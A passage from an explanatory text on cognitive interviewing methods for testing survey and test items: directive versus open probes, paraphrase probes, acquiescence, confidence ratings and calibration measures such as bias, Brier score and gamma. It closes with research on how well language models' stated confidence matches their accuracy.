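The remaining difference between these experiments is how soon people gave their accounts. Most of the people who misjudged the causes of their behaviour explained it within seconds or minutes, so asking promptly does not make reasons reliable. Delay should make them less reliable still, since Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time as people forget what was present and fill the gaps with what usually matters.

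This affects a common way of combining reports, in which researchers ask "what" during the task and "why" later. Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, used it with seven newly qualified doctors in a Danish emergency department. While the doctors examined patients over 60, the interviewer prompted them to say what they were thinking and reminded them not to give their reasons. The doctors read the transcript an average of 16 days later (44 days in one case) and explained why they had thought and acted as they did.

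The transcript is a good cue because it records what the doctors said at the time, so they could hardly claim to have suspected pneumonia from the start if they had first talked about heart failure, but it does not establish their reasons. After two weeks, a doctor can explain a decision from medical knowledge, as a colleague reading the transcript could, and may also know how the patient fared. Gamborg and colleagues merged each doctor's two transcripts before analysing them. A developer who does the same with students should mark the later reasons as later, so that readers can tell which statements the students made while solving the problem.

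## Interviewer probes and what they do to the answers

Much of what people say in a cognitive interview is a reply to something the interviewer asked. A probe may bring out a thought the person had but would not have mentioned. It may also give them a thought they did not have when they answered the survey question, and the reply can sound the same in both cases.

Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a training guide for people who test survey questions, gives an example of someone who hardly needs probing. Asked how many times they have talked to a doctor in the last 12 months, the person thinks aloud about a neighbour who is a doctor, a yearly check-up, specialists for a knee and a cough, the children's paediatrician and a chiropractor, then says they can't give a number because they don't know what the interviewer wants. The designer learns that the question has to say whose visits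 count and which practitioners are doctors. But Willis adds that many people are not good at thinking aloud, even after training, and simply answer the question. If this person had just said "four", the designer would have needed probes to discover these problems.

### Four steps from question to answer

Interviewers often choose their probes using a model that Willis credits to Tourangeau (1984). It divides answering a survey question into four steps, which *Cognitive interviews*, a chapter of an online guide, calls comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. With the doctor question, people have to decide what "talked to a doctor" covers (comprehension), remember their visits (retrieval), and count the visits or estimate a total, working out which fell within the year (judgment). They then put the total into a form that the question allows, such as "three or more", and may adjust it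 before they say it (response). Willis calls the third step "decision processes" and includes in it how much effort people make and whether they want to tell the truth.

People usually do most of the work on a test item in the judgment step. In the runner question, they have almost nothing to retrieve unless they have met the puzzle before, but they have to work out the new order of the runners. They can also fail at comprehension, by thinking they are passing the leader, or at response, by working out "second" and then ticking the wrong box.

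| Probe | Step it mainly addresses | What the reply might show about the runner question |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you repeat the question in your own words?" | Comprehension | Whom the person thinks they passed |
| "What does 'place' mean to you here?" | Comprehension | Whether they took "place" to mean their rank in the race |
| "How do you remember that?" | Retrieval | Whether they knew the puzzle already |
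| "How did you arrive at that answer?" | Judgment | Whether they worked out the order or guessed |
| "Was that easy or hard to answer?" | Any of the four | That something held them up, but not what |

*Probes adapted from the guide by Willis.*

Asking about a single term reveals words that people don't know. When Willis and his colleagues tested a question about "vocational rehabilitation", some people thought it meant any kind of physical therapy, so the team proposed "job rehabilitation" instead. A developer of a reading test could make the same change only if the test doesn't measure vocabulary.

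People can know every word of a question and still interpret it differently. Willis describes a question about how long someone had used a cane or a wheelchair. Some people counted from the first use ("since 1960, so about 30 years"), while others added up the periods of actual use and got 10 years. A probe about terms would have missed the problem because nobody had misunderstood one. Asking "How did you get the answer of 10 years?" would find it, although that probe is meant to show how people work out an answer rather than how they read the question.

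The probe about difficulty revealed a problem with the response step in a question about how many miles away a child used to live. Some people struggled to decide between 20 and 25 miles, although the interviewer was going to tick "1–50 miles" in either case. Reading the options aloud would have spared them the effort. A test developer has to interpret replies to this probe differently, because a test needs some items that people find hard. If a student says the runner question was hard, the developer still has to find out whether the reasoning or the wording made it hard.

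Probes work least well for retrieval, because people usually notice only its result. In his slides *Reaction to Kristen Miller's Cognitive Interviewing*, Conrad calls this a weakness of the method and cites his own counts. Across 40 interviews, the interviewers recorded 0.13 problems per question with the meaning of words and 0.11 with logic, such as the use of "and" and "or", but only 0.02 with time periods and 0.04 with memory and mental arithmetic. Wording may in fact be the most common source of problems, or people may have memory problems they can't report.

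Probing for facts can sometimes reveal what people would not admit or do not know about their own answers. In one survey that Willis describes, people said how many hours of a typical working day they spent on strenuous activities such as lifting. When interviewers asked them to describe a typical workday, many who had claimed one to four hours turned out to be office workers who did little or no heavy work. They apparently found it embarrassing to answer "none", and would probably have denied exaggerating if asked directly. A developer can use the same approach on the runner question by asking the student to draw the runners after the overtaking and comparing the drawing with the answer.

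### Scripted and improvised probes

An interviewer can read probes from a script or make them up during the interview. Willis recommends a script when there is time to prepare one and when some interviewers are inexperienced. A script also gives every person the same questions. Improvised probes let the interviewer pursue something nobody expected, and Willis thinks the most productive probes often arise this way. He recommends combining the two. He compares the interviewer to a clinical psychologist, who has guiding principles and perhaps some prepared questions but follows the patient.

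In *Which probes are most useful when undertaking cognitive interviews?*, Priede, Jokinen and colleagues (2014) divided probes more finely, using a scheme from a 2007 review by Beatty and Willis. The scheme considers whether the interviewer wrote the probe in advance and whether something the person said or did prompted it. They used it to sort all 2,955 of the interviewers' probes and encouraging remarks in 49 interviews in England and Finland about trust in the police and courts.

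| Type of probe | When the interviewer asks it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | Written in advance, for everyone | 1,561 |
| Conditional | Written in advance, but only for people who give a certain answer or show a certain behaviour | 237 |
| Emergent | Improvised to follow up something the person said | 1,004 |
| Spontaneous | Improvised on a hunch | 10 |

*Counts from Priede and colleagues; the remaining 143 were remarks such as "I see".*

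The researchers then graded how much they learned from each reply about how the person had understood the question or arrived at an answer. They judged 71% of the replies useful and another 3% very useful. Conditional probes did best. Their odds of getting a less useful reply were less than half those of anticipated probes. Emergent probes did about as well as anticipated ones, and there were only ten spontaneous probes, too few to judge. The odds of a less useful reply were also 1.7 to 1.8 times as high for two of the interviewers as for the third. All three probed in a similar way, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Interviewees' age, sex and education made no detectable difference.

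These grades measure how informative a reply seemed, and nobody checked whether it was true. If someone falsely agrees that they misread a question, the reply looks very informative. Interviewers also used conditional probes only where a person had already shown signs of difficulty, so there was more for these probes to uncover.

Foddy (1998), whose work Priede and colleagues summarise, tested probes on eight survey questions and found that specific probes worked better than general ones. "What do you understand by the term 'unwell'?" did better than "What were you thinking about?" Less educated people had more trouble answering the probes. Priede and colleagues object to parts of his scoring, such as treating a probe as more successful if it drew many different answers, since there may be only two answers to find.

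A non-directive probe can ask about a specific term without suggesting an answer, for example "What does 'unwell' mean to you?" "Did you take 'unwell' to mean only physical illness?" is directive because it suggests a mistake that the person can confirm by saying yes. Willis advises interviewers who want to offer an interpretation to list all the reasonable ones, for instance by asking whether the question was "only about physicians, or about any type of health professional".

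### Probing after each item or at the end

With immediate probing, the interviewer asks about an item as soon as the person has answered it. Survey researchers often call this concurrent probing, which is confusing because the person has already finished answering. With end-of-interview probing, the interviewer waits until the person has answered every item. Willis reports that immediate probing is more common because the information is still fresh in people's minds. He warns that if the interviewer waits, people may no longer remember what they thought and will "fabricate an explanation".

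But he recommends waiting when people will eventually fill in the questionnaire on their own, or when the draft is nearly finished and the designer wants to see how it works under realistic conditions. Both reasons apply to most tests. Immediate probing can also change how people approach later items, as reporting after each task did in the experiment with museum websites. Willis observes that people come to expect the probes and start offering thoughts and criticisms unasked. A survey designer may welcome this, but a student who is looking for flaws in each item is no longer taking the test as other students will.

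A developer can avoid the problem by dividing the students into two groups. One group answers all the items without interruption and provides the scores, and the interviewer asks them about at most two or three items at the end. The other group answers probes after each item, and the developer uses only their explanations.

### Restating the question in one's own words

Interviewers use the paraphrase probe more than most other probes to check comprehension. What it shows depends on both the person's answer and their restatement. Suppose four students answer the runner question, and the interviewer then asks each to repeat it in their own words.

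| Answer | Restatement | Likely explanation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | "I overtake whoever's winning, and you want to know where I am." | The student misread the question. | The student jumped to "first" and later made the question fit the answer. |
| "First" | "I pass the person in second place, and what place am I in?" | The student understood the question but got the order wrong. | The student repeated the words without thinking about what they meant, or misread them the first time. |
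| "Second" | "I pass the person in second place, and what place am I in?" | The student understood the question and solved it. | The student knew the puzzle, or copied the only number in it. |
| "Second" | "I'm winning and somebody overtakes me." | The student misread the question and was right by luck. | The student solved it correctly and slipped when restating it. |

*Invented illustration.*

A wrong restatement is strong evidence that the student misunderstands the item when restating it. The first student cannot have got the idea of overtaking the leader from the item's wording, which never mentions it. The restatement is weaker evidence that the student misunderstood the item when answering. A student who has committed to "first" may reconstruct a question to which "first" would be the right answer, much as people in the experiments with swapped photographs gave reasons for choosing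 the face they had been handed. A recording of the student thinking aloud could settle this, if the student said something like "so I get past the one in front" before answering.

A developer without such a recording can test another wording on other students, for instance by adding that the runner in second place is behind the leader. If fewer of them answer "first", the original wording probably misled some people. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because mentioning the leader might also help students reason about the question as well as read it correctly.

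A restatement that sounds right is weaker evidence than one that sounds wrong. The second student has hardly changed the wording, and people can repeat a sentence they have just read without working out what it implies. Most people could repeat "the lessee shall indemnify the lessor" without being able to say who pays. The item is also often still in front of them, so they reread it to restate it and may notice the word "second" for the first time. Their restatement is then accurate, although they misread the question when they answered it.

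An interviewer can make the probe more demanding by covering the item first, or by asking the student to explain the question without using the words "pass" and "place". If the student says, "There's someone ahead of me, someone just behind the leader, and I get in front of that one", they have described an arrangement of runners that the item leaves unstated. But describing it comes close to solving the puzzle, so a student who answered "first" may now see their mistake. The interviewer should record the original answer before probing and not let the student change it.

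The fourth student shows why interviewers should also probe right answers. This student misread the question but got the same score as someone who understood it, so an interviewer who asked only about mistakes would never find the misreading.

### Probing freely and probing on evidence

In their 2004 chapter *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, Conrad and Blair examined what happens when interviewers may probe whatever they like. Eight interviewers each held five interviews with a 49-question questionnaire on subjects such as nutrition, AIDS and computer use. Four had each been testing questionnaires for more than five years and worked as they usually did. The other four had little or no experience of cognitive interviews, and the researchers trained them for two days in a restricted method.

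In the restricted method, people thought aloud, and the interviewer could probe only if the person showed a sign of difficulty, such as a long silence, halting speech or an open complaint. The probe had to mention that sign, as in "You took some time to answer; can you tell me why?" If someone answered smoothly and had little to add, the interviewer said nothing. The aim was to avoid pressing people to explain answers they had retrieved automatically. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, people have nothing to report about how they reached such answers.

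The free group, made up of experienced interviewers, probed 4.2 times as often as the restricted group, but only 13% of their probes followed up a possible sign of difficulty, compared with 61% of the restricted group's. For every 100 probes by the restricted group, the free group therefore made about 420, but the two groups followed up signs of difficulty about equally often, with 61 such probes in the restricted group and around 55 in the free group. Nearly all of the additional probes concerned things that had given the person no visible trouble. Over a third of the free group's probes asked what a term meant although nothing suggested that the person had misunderstood it.

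The free group reported 1.5 times as many problems, but the kinds of problem were much the same. The restricted interviewers may have missed the additional problems, or the probing may have created them. Since nobody knew what the people interviewed had been thinking, Conrad and Blair tested whether others heard the same problems. Four coders listened to all 40 recordings and judged whether each answer showed a problem.

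They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, the same scale that Byrd and colleagues used for their raters. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each hear a problem in 20 of 100 answers. By chance they would agree about 68 answers, having both heard a problem in 4 and neither in 64. If they agree about 78, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.31, which was the average kappa between interviewers and coders. In this example, both judges hear a problem in only 9 answers, and each hears a problem in 11 answers where the other does not.

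| Judgment | Free probing | Restricted probing |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a problem? (interviewer and coder) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Is there a problem? (two coders) | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| If both heard a problem, what type is it? (interviewer and coder) | 0.39 | 0.47 |

*Average kappa in the experiment by Conrad and Blair.*

Agreement was low in both groups, but higher with restricted probing. Only the difference in the first row was statistically reliable. The number of problems also depended heavily on how many coders had to hear them. Per question, there were 0.42 problems that at least one coder heard, 0.09 that at least two heard, and 0.004 that all four heard. A developer who has only one person listening to the recordings could therefore count more than four times as many problems as one who requires a second opinion.

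Conrad and Blair printed an exchange that shows how a free probe can make a recording harder to judge. An interviewer asks whether the local police take domestic violence seriously enough or treat it as a family matter. The person correctly restates the question as whether the police take it seriously or consider it none of their business. The interviewer still asks what "just a family matter" means. The person now has to give something like a definition, and if it is vague, one listener may conclude that the person misunderstood the phrase, while another may conclude that they understood it well in context.

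In an example from Conrad's slides, the interviewer asks how serious a threat AIDS is to a person's health. After a brief "um", the respondent answers "extremely serious". When the interviewer asks what the question meant, the respondent replies, "I don't know, I'm kind of confused", and begins to wonder whether it depends on the person's size or age. The probe was open and suggested no answer. It may have revealed a real uncertainty that the quick answer had hidden, but people may also take such a probe as a hint that their answer was wrong.

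The experiment's one serious weakness is that the interviewers who probed freely also had more experience and education. They may have noticed real problems that were too subtle for the coders to detect, whose training resembled that of the restricted group. Conrad and Blair reply that the coders agreed with one another about the free interviews no more than they agreed with the interviewers who conducted them. This suggests that the recordings were ambiguous.

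Their 2009 article, whose abstract Conrad reproduces on his web page *Cognitive Interviewing*, offers a better answer. It compares the same kinds of probing, probably in the same interviews, so it is best not counted as a second experiment. In both groups, when interviewers went beyond what the person had said, they tended to report problems that most of the judges did not hear, so experience alone cannot explain it. The article calls these reports false alarms, but the judges heard only a recording, and the majority could also be wrong.

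It found that the judges disagreed about individual answers but agreed fairly well, across the interviews as a whole, about which questions most needed repair. A developer can therefore be more confident in a ranking of items based on many interviews than in the finding that item 7 confused one particular student.

### Agreeing with a problem the interviewer suggests

Interviewers may also name the problem they suspect. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people then confirm problems they never had. They ran the experiment as part of testing a health questionnaire for Latinos in the United States. The questionnaire had 45 questions on subjects such as family, gender roles and personal beliefs, and each person answered 30 or 33 of them, depending on their sex.

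For every question, the researchers invented an interpretation they thought people were very unlikely to have. One question asked how important it was that people are judged by their own actions, not their relatives'. After the answer, the interviewers read one of two scripted probes. The directive probe was "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" The non-directive probe asked whom the person had pictured doing the judging. If someone could not answer, the interviewer could read out a list that included strangers, family, friends and acquaintances.

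The researchers randomly assigned people to directive or non-directive probes and held 123 interviews. They had the resources to analyse 67, chosen at random, of which 41 used directive probes and 26 used non-directive ones. Two coders sorted the replies and agreed closely (kappa = 0.83).

| Reply to the probe | Directive probes (41 people) | Non-directive probes (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
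| The unlikely interpretation and another one | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| A different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| "No", without giving another interpretation | 41.6% | Not possible |

*Average share of each person's replies, from Conrad, Davis and colleagues; they could not classify 3.1% of the replies to non-directive probes.*

People who heard the unlikely interpretation from the interviewer gave it as their only interpretation four times as often as people who got the open question. Those who got the open question gave a different interpretation more than five times as often as those who heard the unlikely one. (The article's abstract reverses these two ratios.) Because people were assigned to the probes at random, the two groups should have understood the questions in much the same way, so many of those who said yes were probably confirming an interpretation they had not had in mind.

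The ratio of four somewhat overstates the effect. Many of the directive probes asked whether the person had thought "only" or "primarily" of something, and someone who had thought of strangers among others could easily miss that word and say yes. It seems fairer to count everyone who mentioned the unlikely interpretation at all, which gives 45.2% with directive probes and 22.8% with non-directive ones. On this count, the directive probes produced about half of the confirmations.

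Even the lower ratio assumes that people who got the open question said everything they had thought of. Recognising an idea is easier than coming up with it, so they might have forgotten some of their interpretations, though Conrad, Davis and colleagues think the interval was too short for much forgetting. Even if they remembered an interpretation, they might have left it out because it seemed too obvious to mention. But three quarters of the replies to the open question gave a different interpretation, and only 55% of the replies to directive probes rejected the suggestion. Omissions would have to be very common to account for the whole gap.

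The effect depended strongly on education. People without a bachelor's degree confirmed the unlikely interpretation, alone or with another, in 53% of their replies to directive probes, but came up with it in only 21% of their replies to open ones. Among people with a degree, the figures were 31% and 26%. The open probes gave similar results for both groups, while the directive ones made people without a degree appear to misunderstand far more of the questions. A developer who used directive probes could easily conclude that an item was unfair to weaker students when the unfairness came only from the probe.

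The researchers had expected people to say yes partly out of politeness, which some earlier work links to a Latino ideal of being agreeable. They found no sign of this. Mexican Americans confirmed the suggestions about as often as non-Latino whites, and Cuban Americans did so less often. But the comparison group had only ten people, and most of the Latino participants were well used to American culture. People under 35 confirmed more suggestions than people aged 35 to 54. The researchers think people more likely said "yes" to save effort, since it is quicker than explaining what they thought.

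The design has some weaknesses. The researchers did not assign the seven interviewers to the probes at random or record who conducted which interview, so a persuasive interviewer could have contributed to the result. The suggestions were also deliberately far-fetched. Conrad, Davis and colleagues suspect that people would say yes even more readily to a plausible mistake. In real interviews, the interviewer suggests a mistake because it seems plausible.

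On test items, unlike survey questions, people have a motive to accept a suggested misreading. A student who has just answered "first" and then hears "Did you think you were passing the leader?" may agree, because misreading a question is less embarrassing than getting it wrong. "Whom did you pass?" is equally specific but doesn't suggest that excuse. Conrad, Davis and colleagues make an exception for probes that check something the person has already said or implied. If a student has said "so I get past the front one", the interviewer can ask whether "the front one" means the leader.

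### The case for asking anyway

Thinking aloud without probes also has drawbacks. Willis points out that it is demanding for participants, many of whom say little while others wander off the subject. Interviewers also get through fewer questions in the same time. Priede and colleagues report that Beatty and Willis, in their review, argue that probes let researchers direct attention to the points they most need to examine.

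Some misunderstandings also give no outward sign. Conrad, Davis and colleagues note that people who are confused by a question usually know it, but people who have misread one think they understood it. They answer without hesitation and have no difficulty to report. The restricted method that Conrad and Blair tested would miss these misunderstandings, because the interviewer probes only after a silence or a stumble. In the testing Willis describes, people who took "vocational rehabilitation" to mean physical therapy could have answered promptly and wrongly.

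Willis answers the objection that probing makes the interview unlike a real survey by arguing that the two have different purposes, since a survey collects answers and a cognitive interview examines the questions. This argument works well for a designer who discards the answers, but less well for a test developer who also wants to know how many students get an item right.

Willis and Schechter (1997) found evidence that the problems identified this way matter outside the laboratory. After cognitive interviews on five survey questions, including the one about strenuous activity, they predicted how answers to the original and revised wordings would differ. They then tested each version on a separate group of people in field surveys. According to Conrad and Blair, the results confirmed the predictions for four of the questions and partly confirmed the fifth. The study cannot separate the contribution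 of the interviews from the skill of the people who revised the questions, but it does show a way to check a probe's findings without relying on anyone's account of their thinking.

How much a developer should probe also depends on how many people they can interview. Willis describes rounds of five to ten. In 2011, Blair and Conrad modelled the chance of finding a problem from three things: how many people have it, how likely the interview is to reveal it when they do, and the number of interviews. Conrad's page of abstracts reports that larger samples kept revealing new problems, including serious ones that small samples had missed. In the simplest version of such a model, if a share p of people have the problem and an interview reveals it with probability d, the chance of finding it at least once in n interviews is

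1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If one student in ten misreads the runner question and the interviewer notices it half the time, ten interviews have a 40% chance of revealing the misreading. Asking every student an open probe might raise the detection rate from 50% to 90%, which would increase the chance of revealing the misreading to 61%. Thirty interviews without the probe would have a 79% chance but would take three times as long.

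The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a probe leads one student in twenty to report a misreading they never had, ten interviews have a 40% chance of producing at least one such report. A single report in ten interviews is therefore poor evidence that the item is at fault, even when the student sounds certain. Asking how sure they are raises the separate question of whether people's confidence tracks their accuracy.

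A reasonable procedure is to ask every student the same open question, whatever their answer, and to follow up only on what they say in reply. The interviewer should record the wording of each probe so that a later reader can see whether "I thought I was passing the leader" was the student's idea or the interviewer's. If a problem appears only in answers to probes, the developer can give the old and new wordings to separate groups of students before changing the item. Survey designers who act on a false alarm may lose a good question. Test developers may also change the item's difficulty and have to measure it again.

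## Asking how sure someone is

Two people answer "second" to the runner question. One worked out the order of the runners, and the other hesitated between "first" and "second" and picked one at random. They get the same score, and if both worked in silence, we can't tell them apart from the recordings either. An interviewer often can by asking how likely their answer is to be right.

Survey designers ask how sure people are for a slightly different reason than test developers do. Willis suggests questions such as "How sure are you that your health insurance covers drug and alcohol treatment?" to find out whether people can recall what a survey asks for. A test developer knows the right answer and can compare a person's confidence with whether they were right. A survey designer usually cannot check the answers, so they look for widespread doubt instead. When Willis and his colleagues tested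 a list of illnesses that radon gas might cause, people tended to be unsure about several of them, and the format encouraged them to guess.

In 1999, Hasan and colleagues asked students taking a test of classical mechanics to rate how sure they were of each answer, on a six-point scale from "totally guessed answer" to "certain". The combination of answer and rating suggested why the student had given that answer (Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff, *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence*).

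| Answer | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A lucky guess | Knowledge of the subject |
| Wrong | A lack of knowledge | A firmly held misconception |

*Likely explanations, after Hasan and colleagues.*

The distinction in the bottom row is useful to teachers, because a student who knows nothing about force needs a different lesson from one who is certain of something false. But the rating doesn't show how the person reached the answer. Someone who remembers the runner question will be sure of "second" without working it out, and the interviewer still needs other probes to find out whether a confident "first" comes from misreading or bad reasoning. If many good students confidently choose the same wrong option, the developer should also check the answer key.

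People also differ in what they take "confident" to mean. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues interviewed ten students who had recently completed a chemistry course and showed them five ways of wording the question. The students thought that questions about confidence were about their skill at taking tests, and that questions about understanding were about the chemistry. One student always felt confident by the end after using the process of elimination, and so could rate a well-placed guess as highly as a worked solution.

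Koevoets-Beach and colleagues therefore recommend asking about understanding if the aim is to make students reflect. Asking about understanding is less suitable for a developer who wants to check the ratings, because the answer key shows whether an answer is right but not whether a student's feeling of understanding is accurate. The students also saw the five wordings side by side, which may have led them to make distinctions they would not have made on a real test.

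### Measuring confidence against accuracy

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% are correct. A simple summary is the bias:

bias = mean confidence − share of answers right

A positive bias means overconfidence. The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then squares the gaps and averages them:

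Brier score = (1/n) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

Suppose Anna answers ten items. She is 90% sure of four answers and gets two of them right, and she is 60% sure of the other six and gets four right. Her mean confidence is 0.72 and her accuracy is 0.60, so her bias is 0.12. At 90%, the two right answers add 0.02 to the sum of squares and the two wrong ones add 1.62. At 60%, the four right answers add 0.64 and the two wrong ones add 0.72. The total is 3.00, so her Brier score is 0.30. If she had said 60% every time, she would have scored 0.24. Her actual score is worse because she was right less often on the answers she was surer of.

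Ben gives the same ratings and also gets six items right, but he is right on all four of his 90% answers and only two of his 60% answers. Carl says 60% every time.

| Person | Bias | Brier score | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Carl | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

*Invented illustration; all three people got six of ten items right.*

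Anna and Ben have the same bias, but only Ben's ratings help a developer pick out the guesses. Carl's bias is perfect, but his ratings are useless for this. So the developer also has to check whether people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. A common measure is the gamma correlation, which compares every right answer with every wrong one and ignores ties. If C is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating and D is the number in which the wrong one does, gamma is (C − D) / (C + D). For Anna, C is 4 and D is 8, so her gamma is −0.33, while Ben's is 1.

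Ten answers are far too few to judge one student. If Anna had got one more of her 90% answers right, her bias would have fallen from 0.12 to 0.02 and her Brier score from 0.30 to 0.22. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had ten answers per person in each condition of one experiment, and they pooled everyone's answers because the measures were so unstable for individuals. A developer can likewise pool students' answers to each item. If 40% of students get the runner question right but their average confidence is 85%, students are making confident mistakes on that item.

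Research on calibration gives a rough idea of what to expect. In the studies that Koriat and colleagues review, people were usually right more often when they were more confident, but only about 75% of the answers they gave with 90% confidence were right, and they were wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be certain.

### Reasons for an answer and reasons against it

An interviewer who wants both an explanation and a confidence rating has to decide which to ask for first. Explaining an answer first might make people overconfident in it. Koriat and colleagues tested this with general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants rated their confidence from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%.

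In one experiment, people answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For another 30, they wrote down one or two reasons after choosing an answer and before rating their confidence. The 66 people who wrote the best reason in favour of their answer were no surer of it than usual (71.6%, compared with 72.2%), and no more accurate. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons when they rate their confidence, so writing one down adds nothing. The experiment doesn't show what happens when someone defends an answer aloud to an interviewer for several minutes.

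Another group had to write the best reason against the answer they had chosen. Their bias fell from 0.074 to 0.052. That drop could have been chance, but their ratings matched their accuracy at each level of confidence reliably better. The task was surprisingly hard, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people because they wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. A third group wrote one reason for their answer and one against it, and improved only slightly. Their reasons against often only qualified their reasons in favour.

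Listing every reason had a larger effect. In an earlier experiment, 68 people wrote down all the reasons they could find for and against both options before choosing, which took about three minutes per question. Their bias fell from 0.091 to 0.028 and their Brier score from 0.246 to 0.209. Nearly two thirds of the fall in bias came from more right answers (66.9%, compared with 62.9%) and the rest from lower confidence. The rise in right answers was not statistically reliable, but the better calibration seems to have come partly from better answers, so an interviewer who used this method would no longer be finding out how students normally do on the item.

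The reasons also show what a confidence rating is based on. People had rated how strong each reason was, and Koriat and colleagues compared these ratings with how sure people were of their answers.

| Strongest link tested | Correlation with confidence |
|---|---|
| Reason for the chosen answer | 0.66 |
| Reason against the rejected answer | 0.39 |
| Reason for the rejected answer | 0.00 |
| Reason against the chosen answer | −0.02 |

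*Strength of the first reason of each kind, from Koriat and colleagues.*

So people's confidence depended on how good a case they could make for their answer and hardly at all on the case against it, even when they had just written down arguments against it. This would explain confident mistakes on the runner question, because "I passed the runner in second place, so I'm ahead of second" sounds convincing and doesn't bring the leader to mind.

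A developer who wants to know how sure students were when they answered should therefore ask right after they answer, before any probe that might bring an objection to mind. Even a paraphrase probe could do so if it makes the student reread the item.

### Whether rating confidence changes the score

Asking after every answer could still affect the answers that follow. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reviews mixed evidence on this. In one experiment, students who rated their confidence after each item of Raven's Matrices, a test of visual patterns, did better than students who gave no ratings. Industry managers who gave ratings did worse on the same test than managers who gave none, doing better on the easy items but worse on the difficult ones, though the two groups came from separate studies. Ratings did not affect answers to general-knowledge questions.

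Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, suspected that the effect depends on how people see themselves. Repeating the word "confident" after every item might remind self-assured people that they are good at such tests and remind others that they are not. To separate the effect of the word from that of judging one's own answer, they gave 102 people 12 Raven's items and asked each of three groups a different question after every item. One group rated how confident they were in their answer. Another rated how confident they were that two coloured squares, unrelated to the test, matched. The third rated how closely the squares matched.

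The three groups had almost the same average scores, between 6.9 and 7.2. But among people who had predicted they would score high, those who had to say how confident they were in their answers did better than those whose question didn't mention confidence. The question about confidence in the squares had a similar effect, which suggests that scores can change without people reflecting on their answers.

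In a second experiment with 121 people, Double and Birney compared "How confident are you…?" with "How likely is it…?" The first wording lowered the scores of people who had expected to do badly, and the second had no detectable effect. Double and Birney suggest that rewording the question may solve the problem, but the effects of the two wordings did not differ reliably from each other, which weakens the evidence. The results also differed from those of the earlier experiment, which had found mainly a benefit among people with high expectations. In both experiments, the researchers left out everyone with two or fewer right answers, including a quarter of the people in the second.

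However, ratings made with the new wording were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gamma correlation between ratings and right answers was 0.68 with "confident" and 0.44 with "likely". A developer who adopts the new wording to protect the scores may get less useful ratings.

Evidence from school tests is more reassuring. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?*, followed children for three years and concluded that the ratings did not change their performance. Ratings may affect other tasks more. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* reports that they harm decisions about what people perceive. As with probes after each item, it is safest to collect ratings only from students whose scores the developer doesn't need.

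Rating confidence in each answer may also distort people's replies to closing questions such as "How many do you think you got right?" According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, people who had rated every answer on a reasoning test judged their overall performance less accurately than people who had not. Their final estimates stayed closer to what they had predicted before the test, perhaps because the ratings kept their attention on their opinion of themselves.

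### How sure language models say they are

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, will also give a percentage if a user asks how sure it is of an answer. Researchers can then calculate its bias and Brier score as they would for a person.

Language models, like people, are overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered 2026 study, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering gave more finely graded confidence estimates.

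Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested the hard end of this range. They had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself as having at least a 50% chance of solving, then state a probability for each. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it solved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, and stating 10.3% for every problem would have given a better score of about 0.09.

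The selection probably made the result worse. Anyone who picks the tasks they feel good about will pick many that they have overrated, so the model's estimates might have been more accurate for a random set of open problems. But people who ask a model which problems it can solve get the same kind of selection, so they have reason to be wary of its estimates.

More capable models are not always better judges of their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and compared their Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. Like Anna, these models would have done better with less definite ratings.

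Small models' confidence ratings can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with three to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A developer cannot use such ratings to identify guesses, because most answers get nearly the same one.

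The model may still contain better information than it states. The same paper reports that a measure calculated from the model's internal scores for possible next words separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. It also cites a 2026 study in which the signal related to actual accuracy and the signal behind the stated number lay in unrelated directions within the model's internal activity. If this holds generally, training a model to state its confidence well may partly involve connecting these two signals.

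### A model that can see its own first answer

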